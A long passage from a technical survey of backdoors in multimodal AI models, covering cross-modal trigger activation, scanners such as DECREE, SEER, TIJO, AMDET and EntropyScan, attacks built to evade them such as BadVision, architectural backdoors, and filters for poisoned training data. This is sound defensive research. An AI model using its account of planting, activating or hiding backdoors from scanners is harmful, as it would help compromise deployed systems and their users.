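|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 81.5% | 99.5% | 18.0 points |
| Audio | 98.5% | 99.2% | 0.7 points |
| Text vectors | 99.2% | 99.4% | 0.2 points |

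Most of the success in this set-up thus comes from a weakness that the clean model already has. The inputs are adversarial examples, and the backdoor makes them somewhat more reliable. Wang and colleagues argue that their attack also has the advantage of needing no feedback from the deployed system. But their attacker already has copies of the encoder and the language model, and an attacker who also had a copy of the clean connector could prepare inputs without that feedback too.

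In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in the language model using text alone, left the vision encoder unchanged, and tried to activate the backdoor through images. They applied 16 combinations of trigger and target behaviour to each of 13 models, producing 208 backdoored models. They excluded 26 of these from the tests with real photographs because they gave empty or non-English answers or always showed the target behaviour.

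Their main measure compares the effect of the picture with that of the original text trigger:

$$\text{ReI} = \frac{a_{\text{picture}} - a_{\text{none}}}{a_{\text{text}} - a_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $a$ is the attack success rate under each condition. When the picture makes the target less likely, the denominator is $a_{\text{none}}$ instead. Most scores were above 0, and some were above 1, meaning the picture worked better than the original trigger. But a high score doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor is dangerous. If the text trigger raises the success rate from 10% to 12% and the picture raises it to 16%, the score is 3, even though the attack with the picture fails 84% of the time.

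Many of these tests also altered the model's internal representation of the picture, not the picture itself. They show that the language model will respond to the signal if it arrives by the visual route, but an attacker still has to find a picture that produces the signal. Cross-modal activation with actual pictures is possible but far from universal. The researchers attempted it on eight backdoored models, with 100 photographs each, and succeeded with all 100 for one model, 83 for another, 48 for a third and only 4 for two others. For the remaining three models, they succeeded with none within the limit they had set.

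### Access and the limits of a "not applicable" label

Both attacks require much more than the ability to upload a file. In the connector attack, the attacker supplies the connector and has copies of the public encoder and language model. The attacker does not need to see the deployed system's internals or the victim's data, but the crafted input must be submitted with a matching prompt. This is easy for an attacker who uses the product directly, but harder for one who plants a picture for other people to submit.

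In *Under the Skin*, the attacker knows the model's weights, the original text trigger and the behaviour it produces, but need not have planted the backdoor. Anyone who has the weights and learns the trigger could try to exploit the backdoor. Publishing the trigger of a backdoored model that companies still use might therefore create a risk even in products where nobody can enter that trigger.

Attackers can sometimes activate a backdoor through a different modality from that of its original trigger, which weakens a common reason for clearing an interface. Crafted pictures activated an audio-poisoned connector in PandaGPT up to 74.5% of the time. Suppose a company installs such a connector in a product that accepts only pictures. Under the DIFE rules, this pair of backdoor and interface is labelled "not applicable" because the original trigger was a sound. That label is correct for the original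 trigger, but it does not cover an attacker who has copies of the model's parts. An auditor should record which trigger and level of access the label assumes.

A stronger reason for clearing an interface is that none of its inputs pass through the component carrying the backdoor. In ChatBridge, text goes straight to the language model, so a poisoned connector cannot affect a text-only conversation. However, a typed search of a photo collection still relies on a poisoned CLIP image encoder, because the encoder has to process every photo in the collection.

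If inputs pass through the carrier, the auditor can test crafted inputs on the suspect model and a clean version of it. A high success rate on both would suggest a general weakness that replacing the poisoned part will not fix.

A model's design may also limit cross-modal activation. *Under the Skin* attributes the problem to language models that process picture and word vectors in a single sequence, and suggests that separate attention layers for pictures could make such attacks harder. The evidence for this defence is preliminary.

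## Scanning a model when the trigger is unknown

Branch swaps and component repair require a known trigger. Someone who has just downloaded a checkpoint usually has only the weights and some ordinary pictures or prompts. Most scanners designed for this situation use trigger inversion. They use optimisation to search for an input pattern that behaves like a trigger, and the result indicates whether the model is backdoored.

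### Why a small pattern is suspicious

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner, takes each category in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that moves every picture into that category. Such a pattern always exists, because covering most of a picture will change its category in any classifier. But a backdoor lets a small pattern do this, so if one category needs a much smaller pattern than the others, it is probably an attacker's target.

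An image encoder has no categories to scan. A defender could train a classifier on the encoder's vectors and scan that, but in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), Feng, Tao and colleagues show that this can miss a backdoor. They poisoned an encoder so that pictures with the trigger would get vectors similar to that of a photograph of the digit 1. Neural Cleanse gave a digit classifier built on this encoder an anomaly score of 2.18, above its threshold of 2. Classifiers of traffic signs and everyday objects built on the same encoder scored only 1.49 and 1.23, because neither had a category for the target. A defender would therefore have to guess the target before choosing which classifier to train.

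Their own scanner, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. The attack moves all triggered pictures to nearly the same place in the vector space, and DECREE relies on this side effect. The table shows the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random pictures.

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean encoder | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Backdoored encoder | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

DECREE therefore doesn't need the target. It looks for a pattern that makes unrelated pictures similar to one another, wherever they end up.

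The search starts with a random pattern $t$ and a mask $m$. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it completely). Applying them to a picture $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

DECREE applies the same pattern to a batch of ordinary pictures, encodes them, and calculates the similarity of every pair. It then adjusts $m$ and $t$ repeatedly to solve

$$\min_{m,\,t} \; \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{average } \cos\big(E(x'_p),\, E(x'_q)\big) > 0.99$$

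where $E$ is the encoder and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. The final score divides the size of the recovered mask by the largest size possible for that encoder's input. Feng and colleagues classify an encoder as backdoored if the score is below 0.1.

The threshold does not limit the size of the attacker's real trigger. In one test, the trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the picture, and the recovered pattern scored only 0.037. With a square covering 19.1%, the score was 0.049. Feng and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns only part of the trigger, so a smaller pattern is enough to activate the backdoor.

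In tests on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders, DECREE missed three of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the clean ones. In all three misses, the attacker's target was a set of captions instead of a single picture, which probably left the triggered vectors less tightly grouped. Scanning a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, and the method still worked when the pictures used for the scan came from a different dataset than the encoder's training data.

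These tests covered only patch triggers and attacks that worked very well. In a separate test, DECREE failed to detect an encoder poisoned by CTRL, an attack that spreads its trigger over the whole picture, because it gave the encoder a score of about 0.23.

### A backdoor that DECREE missed

Liu and Zhang ran DECREE on two encoders poisoned with BadVision, an attack that makes a chatbot describe a picture of the attacker's choice. DECREE flags encoders that score below 0.1, and it missed both of these. The CLIP encoder scored 0.220 and the EVA encoder 0.498, close to the scores of clean encoders. DECREE did flag both encoders that they poisoned with BadEncoder.

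The EVA result is the fairer comparison, because BadEncoder hardly worked on CLIP. DECREE still detected BadEncoder on CLIP, but it missed another attack that did work.

BadVision was designed to evade DECREE. Part of its training keeps the encoder's response to other patterns normal, so a search that misses the real trigger finds little else. Feng and colleagues had tried a simpler way of evading DECREE, their own scanner. It raised the score to 0.14, above the threshold, but reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 69.9%. They concluded that an attacker would find it hard to have both stealth and a high success rate, but BadVision achieved both.

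A defender can also miss a backdoor by scanning too early. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the victim fine-tunes the encoder on clean data.

### Searching for the target as well

DECREE does not reveal what the attacker wants the trigger to do. With CLIP, a scanner can also search for this target, because the text encoder maps possible targets into the same vector space as the images. But it can't try every text, because the target could be any phrase, and Neural Cleanse needs more than ten hours to scan just the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

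Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *SEER*, avoid this by treating the target as another unknown in the optimisation. Their search adjusts the mask, the pattern and a target vector $F$ together:

$$\min_{m,\,t,\,F} \; (1 - S) + \lambda_1 \|m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|F - F_0\|_2, \qquad S = \text{average } \cos\big(E(x'),\, F\big)$$

The first term brings the altered pictures and the target vector together. The second keeps the mask small. The third keeps $F$ near its starting point $F_0$, the average vector of the 49,152 entries in CLIP's vocabulary, so that the search stays among plausible texts. After each round, SEER ranks the vocabulary by similarity to $F$. In one backdoored model whose target was "airplanes", that word rose from 34,662nd place to first after one round. In a clean model, the highest-ranked words were largely unrelated and their order kept changing.

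The decision depends on the similarity $S$, which SEER converts into an anomaly index:

$$\text{AI} = -\log(1 - S)$$

Zhu and colleagues classify a model as backdoored if the index is above 3, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95 if the logarithm is natural. In their main tests, SEER found 46 of 50 backdoored models and flagged none of the 50 clean ones. It found all ten models in which the trigger covered the whole picture, possibly because its verdict does not depend on the size of the recovered pattern. BadEncoder was the hardest attack to detect, with an average index of 3.25, and SEER missed two of its ten models.

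SEER searches for the attacker's target text, not a text trigger. Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker changed the image encoder but not the text encoder, so SEER cannot find a nonsense word that redirects typed queries.

### Searching for two triggers

*TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) does search for a text trigger. It targets the dual-key backdoors of Walmer and colleagues, which need both a patch and a word. Searching for either one alone fails on a well-made backdoor of this kind, because neither has the attacker's intended effect without the other.

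TIJO therefore adjusts both at once. For each possible answer $y$, it solves

$$\min_{w,\,d} \; \text{average loss}\big(y,\; f(q + w,\; D(x) + d)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $q$ is the question, $w$ is the candidate text trigger, and $D$ is the object detector that processes the picture first. The loss is low when the model gives the answer $y$. TIJO adds the image part of the trigger, $d$, to the detector's output rather than to the picture, because the detector may fail to detect an unfinished patch, and the search then couldn't improve it. For the text part, TIJO estimates which vocabulary word would reduce the loss most and switches to it.

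After trying every answer, TIJO takes the lowest loss and passes it to a small classifier, which Sur and colleagues trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. The table gives the AUC for searches of text, pictures or both. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Backdoor's trigger | Text search | Image search | Joint search |
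|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Optimised patch | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Word and patch together | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

An image search was almost perfect on patch triggers but close to chance on word triggers, and a text search showed the reverse. A joint search did almost as well as the better single search on these simpler backdoors, and it was the only one that worked well on dual-key backdoors.

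However, the extra freedom also makes clean models look more like backdoored ones. Sur and colleagues found pairs of artificial triggers that could change the answers of clean models too. The success rate of the recovered triggers therefore barely distinguished dual-key models from clean ones (AUC 0.53), so TIJO has to rely on the loss. A few clean models also had losses near zero, and the researchers call these cases "natural trojans".

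TIJO also requires a fixed list of answers and a collection of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored. A company that has downloaded a chatbot is unlikely to have either.

### Text encoders

Lyu describes backdoor detection for text as relatively unexplored compared with images. One difficulty is that words can't be changed gradually, whereas a search for an image trigger can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helped. The number of candidates also grows quickly with the trigger's length, which the defender doesn't know. CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 entries allows about 2.4 billion triggers of two entries and 119 trillion of three. TIJO's method of switching words needs a target answer, but a text encoder outputs only vectors.

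AMDET, the scanner proposed in *Assimilation Matters* (Wang et al., 2025), inserts an artificial vector $v$ near the start of each prompt instead of searching for words. It does this after the encoder has converted the prompt's words into vectors. The artificial vector can change gradually and does not have to correspond to any word.

The search relies on an effect that the researchers call feature assimilation. In a poisoned text encoder, the trigger attracts most of the attention, and the vectors for all the words in the prompt become alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8. AMDET looks for a $v$ that does the same, by minimising

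$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -A(v) + \lambda D(v) + \gamma R(v)$$

$A$ is the similarity among the word vectors in a prompt that contains $v$. $D$ is the similarity between the encoder's output with and without $v$. $R$ compares the suspect encoder with an earlier version assumed to be clean, when both receive the prompt with $v$. A low total means that $v$ dominates the prompt, changes its meaning, and has a different effect in the suspect encoder than in the clean one. AMDET needs the clean version, since it found none of the backdoored encoders in a test without the $R$ term.

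OpenAI's official CLIP also contains vectors of this kind. When Wang and colleagues put one into an image generator's prompts, the generator produced almost the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. They attribute this to an inherent weakness like the ones that adversarial examples exploit. To separate such natural features from planted backdoors, they shift $v$ slightly in various directions and measure how the loss changes. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted backdoor but is irregular around a natural feature.

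Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 they had fine-tuned on clean captions. It averaged 91.87% precision, 88.89% recall and an F1 score of 89.90%. A scan took five to six minutes on one graphics card.

The F1 score hides a considerable number of false alarms. For CLIP encoders with a text target, precision was 87.30% and recall 91.67%. If this test had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, as the totals suggest, the share of clean encoders that raised an alarm was

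$$\frac{0.9167 \times (1 - 0.8730)}{0.8730} \approx 13\%$$

At these rates, if one in a hundred downloaded encoders were backdoored, about 94% of the alarms would be false. On SigLIP, another image-text model, AMDET raised no false alarms but missed about a fifth of the backdoored encoders.

AMDET is designed for triggers that replace the meaning of the whole prompt. Triggers that change only one attribute, like the black-and-white trigger in *Rickrolling the Artist*, leave the meaning of the other words intact, so they may not cause the assimilation that AMDET detects.

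### Looking for traces on clean pictures

In a multimodal language model, the target can be any text, and searching for a trigger is even harder. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by giving the model ordinary pictures and checking whether it distributes its attention over them unusually.

The measurement comes from the first layer of the language model. Let $a_j$ be the attention that the model pays to image token $j$ when it writes the next word. EntropyScan converts these values into shares and calculates their Tsallis entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

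$$P_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}, \qquad H = 1 - \sum_j P_j^2$$

If four image tokens each receive a quarter of the attention, $H$ is 0.75. If one receives 70% and the others 10% each, $H$ falls to 0.48.

Ge and colleagues calculate $H$ for 200 clean pictures in both the suspect model and the developer's official release. They score each picture by how far its $H$ lies from the official model's typical value. They classify the suspect model as backdoored if its scores are consistently larger, with an AUC of at least 0.8 between the two sets. The method requires access to both models' weights, but not to the trigger, the target or the training data. Checking a model takes about four seconds on four graphics cards.

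The detection method was tested on 96 backdoored and 96 clean versions of two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter. It detected 97.3% of the backdoored models on average across the attack settings, with no false alarms. The clean versions were good controls because they were trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones, but without poisoned data. However, the average makes the method look better than it is, because four of the eight settings used VL-Trojan, an attack that a much simpler clustering method also detected every time.

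ShadowCast, which makes the model mistake one concept for another, was harder to detect. With 0.14% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 16.2% of the time and the AUC was 0.766, below the cut-off. With 0.57% poisoned, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time and the AUC rose to 0.836. Stronger attacks are thus easier to detect, but an attack that works one time in six could still do harm. When Ge and colleagues trained a ShadowCast model to hide its attention pattern, the AUC fell from 0.906 to 0.813, only just above the cut-off.

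All the test models were lightly fine-tuned versions of the official releases. If a hospital retrained such a model extensively on X-rays, the model's attention might change far more, and Ge and colleagues did not measure how often that would cause a false alarm.

A backdoor in the vision encoder could be hard for EntropyScan to detect. BadVision leaves the encoder's vectors for clean pictures roughly unchanged and doesn't alter the language model, so the language model's attention to clean pictures should hardly change either. A poisoned connector may be easier to detect, because in the ProjLens experiments it shifted the vectors of clean pictures too. The EntropyScan tests covered neither case.

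### Which backdoors each scanner can reach

| Scanner | Part examined | What it looks for | What it needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Image encoder | A small image pattern that makes pictures alike | Clean pictures |
| SEER | CLIP's image encoder, with the text encoder as a guide | An image pattern and its target text | Clean pictures and a vocabulary |
| TIJO | Question-answering model | A word and an image signal that work together | Clean examples, a list of answers, and models known to be clean or backdoored |
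| AMDET | Text encoder | A vector that takes over any prompt | Prompts and a clean earlier version |
| EntropyScan | First layer of the language model | Unusual attention to clean pictures | Clean pictures and the official release |

DECREE searches for image patterns, so a clean result on a CLIP checkpoint is no evidence about the text encoder. It would have nothing to find in a model backdoored with BadTextTower, which can redirect typed searches but leaves the image encoder unmodified. Similarly, AMDET would not examine the image encoder, which is where BadEncoder places its backdoor. Anyone who plans to use both encoders has to scan both.

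Even that can miss a backdoor whose trigger enters through one encoder while the altered weights are in the other, as in the image-encoder control for BadTextTower. DECREE would probably miss that backdoor because the trigger is not in the image, and AMDET would probably miss it because the text encoder is clean. To find it, a scanner would need to search for a text trigger while measuring its effect on the image-text score. TIJO does something similar for question-answering models, which have a fixed list of answers, but CLIP has no such list.

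### A backdoor outside the weights

All five scanners are designed for backdoors in learned weights. A model file may also contain the computation graph, which specifies the operations to run on the input. An attacker can add a branch to this graph that outputs zero until the trigger appears and then overrides the model's normal result. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys such attacks.

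Retraining does not remove such a branch, because the branch doesn't depend on what the model has learned. Childress and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights of an image classifier and trained it again on clean data. The added branch still worked 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for an ordinary BadNets backdoor. Comparing the model's weights with an official release might also miss the attack, since all the original weights could be unchanged.

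According to the survey, trigger inversion rarely finds these backdoors, probably because the search proceeds by small improvements. If the branch outputs exactly zero until the whole trigger is present, an almost correct pattern produces no more response than a random one.

A graph is easier to read than millions of weights. If a file is supposed to contain a standard model, a defender can compare its operations with the published design, or load only the weights into trusted code, which discards any added branch. Inspection by eye is less dependable. In a user study that the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. The compiler, which translates the graph into instructions for a particular chip, can also add the branch after the inspection if it is malicious.

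It is unclear whether attackers use this method. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings. These include some suspected architectural backdoors but appear to include other kinds of problems too. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate the suspicious branches.

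### A limit on what any scanner can do

Better scanners will not necessarily find every backdoor in the weights. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that an attacker can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. As Childress and colleagues summarise the result, the altered weights are computationally indistinguishable from clean ones. This means that for every test $T$ that runs in a feasible amount of time,

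$$\big|\Pr[T(\text{backdoored model}) = 1] - \Pr[T(\text{clean model}) = 1]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

where $T$ outputs 1 to raise an alarm. Such a test would flag backdoored and clean models almost equally often.

The proof has two main versions, which differ in what the defender can examine. The first applies to any model but covers only a defender who submits inputs and observes the outputs. It assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures. The second holds even if the defender can read all the weights and the training data, but it applies only to a restricted type of network, in which some of the weights are random numbers that the attacker chooses and training never changes. It assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors has no efficient solution.

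CLIP and LLaVA are not networks of that restricted type, so the second version does not show that a backdoor in their weights can be hidden from someone who reads those weights. The theorem also doesn't imply that published attacks are undetectable. BadEncoder, for example, is not based on a cryptographic problem, and it leaves a trace that DECREE can find in seconds.

A failed scan also does not show that an attack has reached the theoretical limit. DECREE did not detect BadVision, but it had only the suspect encoder and some clean images. OrthoPurify, which also had the original encoder's weights, removed most of the backdoor's effect.

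## Finding poisoned examples in training data

Someone who trains or fine-tunes a model has both the weights and the training data, so they can try to remove the poisoned examples and retrain. Most filters rely on poisoned examples being separable from clean ones in some internal representation, such as an encoder's vectors or a language model's attention. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing outliers in such representations as a common defence.

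The assumption that poisoned examples produce different internal activations from clean ones comes from work on classifiers. A backdoored traffic-sign classifier, for example, gives stop signs with stickers the same label as real speed-limit signs, but it relies on the sticker in the first case and the sign in the second, so its activations should differ. Activation clustering, an early filter, sorts the activations of all examples with one label into two groups, in the hope that one group will contain the poisoned examples. This works only if the trigger affects the representation strongly compared with the other features the model has learned.

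### Outliers in CLIP's training data

Image-caption pairs have no class labels, so activation clustering doesn't directly apply to CLIP. Huang and colleagues instead measured how closely other examples surround each image in CLIP's vector space. They trained CLIP on poisoned versions of the web dataset CC3M, using the 2.3 million pairs they could still download. Poisoned images had much sparser neighbourhoods than clean ones.

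Training moves images with the trigger away from ordinary images in the model's embedding space. The detector compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs. If 0.01% of the data are poisoned, a batch contains only 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so the nearest neighbours of a poisoned image are usually distant clean examples. An ordinary photo of a dog, by contrast, has many similar photos and captions nearby.

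One of the scores they tested is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF). Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an image vector $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

A score near 1 means that $q$ is about as isolated as its neighbours. With $k = 3$, if $d_k(q)$ is 0.9 and the neighbours' distances are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.45, the score is (3 + 3 + 2)/3, or about 2.7. Dividing by the neighbours' distances allows for clean pictures of rare subjects, which can also lie in sparse regions. Huang and colleagues normally used $k = 16$.

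The table compares SLOF with two filters designed for supervised classifiers. The scores are AUC values, given as percentages.

| Image encoder and trigger | Poisoned share | Attack success | SLOF | Cognitive Distillation | Anti-Backdoor Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 99.86% | 97.17% | 27.86% |
| ResNet-50, slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 99.85% | 99.19% | 56.07% |
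| ResNet-50, patch with unaltered captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 97.10% | 48.68% | 63.50% |
| ViT-B/16, patch | 0.1% | 99.8% | 96.42% | 8.40% | 29.19% |
| ViT-B/16, three triggers and targets | 0.1% | 36.2% | 86.16% | 51.70% | 30.29% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning flags the examples with the lowest training loss, because classifiers tend to learn a trigger quickly. In CLIP, this loss is noisier because it also depends on the other pairs in the batch. Cognitive Distillation looks for the smallest part of a picture that preserves the model's output. It failed with ResNet-50 when the attacker put the patch only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target. Huang and colleagues suggest that these varied captions gave the model a less uniform signal than the usual template captions. With the patch on ViT-B/16, the AUC was 8.40%. Reversing the ranking would have raised it to 91.60%, but a defender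 without labels could not know to reverse it.

When poison is this rare, even a detector with a near-perfect AUC can raise many false alarms. For the patch on ResNet-50, SLOF flagged 0.25% of the clean pairs when set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. In 2.3 million pairs, it would flag about 220 poisoned pairs and 5,750 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of training pairs with the highest scores on a closely related measure and retrained CLIP from scratch. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of nine attacks, and to 9.6% and 15.0% for the other two. Clean accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

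The batch argument only partly explains why detection works. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch contains about 20 poisoned pairs, so all 16 nearest neighbours of a poisoned image could be poisoned too. Yet the AUC for the patch stayed above 99% at rates up to 5%, which suggests that the poisoned region is sparser than clean regions. At 10%, SLOF's AUC fell to 63.00%, but increasing $k$ to 256 restored it to 99.99%.

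### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also looked at the highest-scoring images in CC3M without adding any poison. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. Others were similar pictures that shared the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These appeared 798 times, or in about 0.03% of the dataset, which is three times the share an attacker needs to plant a patch backdoor.

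To test whether CLIP had learned the cake as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make any picture match the caption. The pattern they found worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test pictures in their own CLIP model. A similar search on a published OpenCLIP model, trained on a larger web dataset, gave 98.92%. As a control, they searched their own model twice for a pattern that would make pictures match "a photo of great white shark", and the success rates were 45.37% and 13.09%.

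This is weaker evidence of an unintended backdoor than it seems, because the cake searches started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values. A cake laid over a photograph could match a caption about a cake in any good CLIP model. A fairer control would start from a picture of a shark. A stronger test would be to retrain CLIP without the 798 pairs and check whether the cake pattern still worked.

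### Filtering before training

Huang and colleagues' detector runs in about 15 minutes on four graphics cards, but it first requires training CLIP on the suspect data, which took roughly 100 GPU-hours per model. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that works before training and uses the encoders of a public CLIP model. The filter checks whether examples with similar pictures also have similar texts, and looks for recurring phrases. A target phrase that appears with many unrelated pictures, for example, is suspicious. Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

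When Li and colleagues ran Huang and colleagues' detector on the same attacks, it found only 7.4% of the poisoned examples on average. For a patch backdoor, it removed 4.80% of the poisoned examples and 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than random removal. This conflicts with the AUC of 99.86% in the original study. The difference might come from the vectors used in the rerun. If they came from a public encoder that was not trained on the poisoned data, as in TraceGuard, training would not have moved the triggered images into a sparse region.

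Removing most of the poisoned examples may not stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.33% of the examples poisoned by ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate after retraining was 94.0%, compared with 93.1% without the filter. In a separate control experiment, removing every poisoned example reduced the success rate to 1.55%. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

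TraceGuard also missed the poison in a test with BadCLIP++ at all four poisoning rates below 5%. It removed 5% to 10% of the examples from clean single-source datasets and 20% from a clean mixture of sources. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a similar problem with clustering filters for text, which may put examples in an abnormal group even when the data is clean.

### How TCAP uses attention

Companies that fine-tune multimodal language models for customers often have to train on data they did not collect. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) proposes a filter for this setting that needs no labels or trusted clean examples. The filter runs every training example through a model already fine-tuned on the suspect data and records which parts of the input each attention head attends to when the model produces the first token of its answer.

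TCAP adds up the head's attention over three parts of the input:

$$\alpha = (\alpha_{\text{system}},\ \alpha_{\text{image}},\ \alpha_{\text{text}})$$

The system part contains the standing instructions and the special tokens that mark whose turn it is, and the text part contains the user's question. On poisoned examples with an image trigger, a few attention heads in the later layers attended much more to the image than usual and much less to the system part, while other heads attended less to the image and more to the system part.

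Liu and colleagues suggest that the attention heads that neglect the system prompt help the backdoor bypass safety limits. Their experiments test this only weakly, because the system prompts mostly specified format, such as answering with the letter of the correct option. The shift in attention can still be useful for detection even if this explanation is wrong.

The filter uses only $\alpha_{\text{system}}$, because the attacker cannot change the system part. It works in four steps:

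1. For each head, TCAP fits a mixture of one to five bell curves to the values of $\alpha_{\text{system}}$ across the dataset and treats a minority group of curves as potentially poisoned.
2. It measures how much the minority group overlaps with the rest, and keeps the ten heads in the last eight layers with the least overlap.
3. Each of these heads counts as a vote against an example if the mixture gives the example more than a 0.01% chance of belonging to the minority group.
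4. A method originally developed for combining the answers of unreliable human annotators estimates how far to trust each head. TCAP removes an example if the combined probability of poisoning exceeds 50%.

The main tests used three models with about 8 billion parameters each. The attack poisoned 10% of the training examples to make the models answer "Backdoor Attack!". The table gives F1 scores on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions.

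| Trigger | InternVL2.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 100.00% | 99.92% | 96.43% |
| Second image blended in | 98.34% | 98.85% | 95.04% |
| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | 92.11% | 89.74% | 86.81% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.20% | 81.64% | 93.41% |
| Change in image frequencies | 85.24% | 88.23% | 82.93% |

TCAP also found text triggers. Its F1 score was 100% on all three models when the trigger was the word "Hello!" before the question, and between 87.57% and 99.94% when the trigger was a type of sentence structure.

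Missing a small number of poisoned examples could still affect the retrained model. With the blended trigger, TCAP missed about 20 of the 622 poisoned examples in the InternVL2.5 test, and the retrained model gave the attacker's answer 0.15% of the time. In the Qwen3-VL test, TCAP missed about 44, and the retrained model gave the attacker's answer 15.62% of the time.

The lowest poisoning rate tested was 5%, or about 310 examples. At that rate the F1 score on LLaVA-NeXT was still 100% for the patch but 81.79% for the wave pattern. TCAP depends on the poisoned examples forming a visible group in the distribution, so its results are little evidence of how well it would work at rates like the 0.01% in Huang and colleagues' study.

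TCAP is also sensitive to its settings. Its F1 score for the wave pattern fell from 89.74% with ten heads to 1.43% with six and 79.66% with twelve. Including all layers lowered it to 13.73%. Liu and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew which examples were poisoned, which a company with an unfamiliar model and unlabelled data would not know.

### Following the first five tokens

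TCAP uses evidence only from the first token of the answer. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Cues* that a backdoor affects several tokens in a row, and their method, EVO-Detect, tracks two sets of measurements, which they call flows, over the first five tokens.

The attention flow records what share of the last layer's attention goes to the image at each step, how concentrated the attention is, and how much it changes from one token to the next.

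The logits flow tests how much the answer depends on each part of the input. At each step $t$, EVO-Detect calculates the probabilities of the next token three times: with the full input, with only the text, and with only the image. It then measures how far the single-input predictions are from the full one:

$$D^{\text{text}}_t = \text{JS}\big(p^{\text{full}}_t,\, p^{\text{text only}}_t\big), \qquad D^{\text{image}}_t = \text{JS}\big(p^{\text{full}}_t,\, p^{\text{image only}}_t\big), \qquad g_t = D^{\text{image}}_t - D^{\text{text}}_t$$

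JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If an image trigger controls the answer, removing the image should change the answer far more than removing the question, so $g_t$ should be strongly negative. A text trigger should make $g_t$ strongly positive.

Some clean questions also depend mostly on one part of the input, so EVO-Detect compares each example's measurements with those of 64 trusted clean examples. It ignores deviations no larger than those of harmless but unusual examples, such as noisy pictures.

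The researchers tested EVO-Detect on Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5. They do not give a poisoning rate in describing these experiments, which makes the scores hard to compare with TCAP's. On ScienceQA with Qwen3-VL, EVO-Detect's F1 score was 87.3% for a fixed phrase in the prompt and 77.2% for a sentence-structure trigger. When the researchers ran TCAP on the same data, it scored 81.0% and 4.2%. Attacks that required both an image trigger and a text trigger succeeded 5.2% of the time after filtering with EVO-Detect and 71.8% after filtering with TCAP, averaged over both models and four datasets.

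These TCAP results are much worse than those reported by its developers, Liu and colleagues. For a blended trigger in InternVL2.5 on ScienceQA, the attack success rate after filtering was 41.1% in the rerun, compared with the 0.15% they reported. TCAP's sensitivity to its settings could explain some of the difference.

A longer view clearly helped EVO-Detect itself. The table shows its F1 scores on Qwen3-VL with different numbers of tokens.

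| Trigger | 1 token | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 24.6% | 42.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% |
| Text | 18.9% | 65.4% | 87.3% | 86.6% |
| Both required | 22.7% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 83.6% |

Static cues may still be useful despite the poor scores for one token. EVO-Detect averages over all the heads in the last layer, whereas TCAP selects a few informative heads and did well with one token in its own tests. Trusted examples, which TCAP doesn't have, also account for part of EVO-Detect's performance. In a separate experiment, the average F1 score was 42.3% with the attention flow alone, 41.4% with the logits flow alone, 68.2% with both, and 88.9% after adding the comparison with clean and unusual examples.

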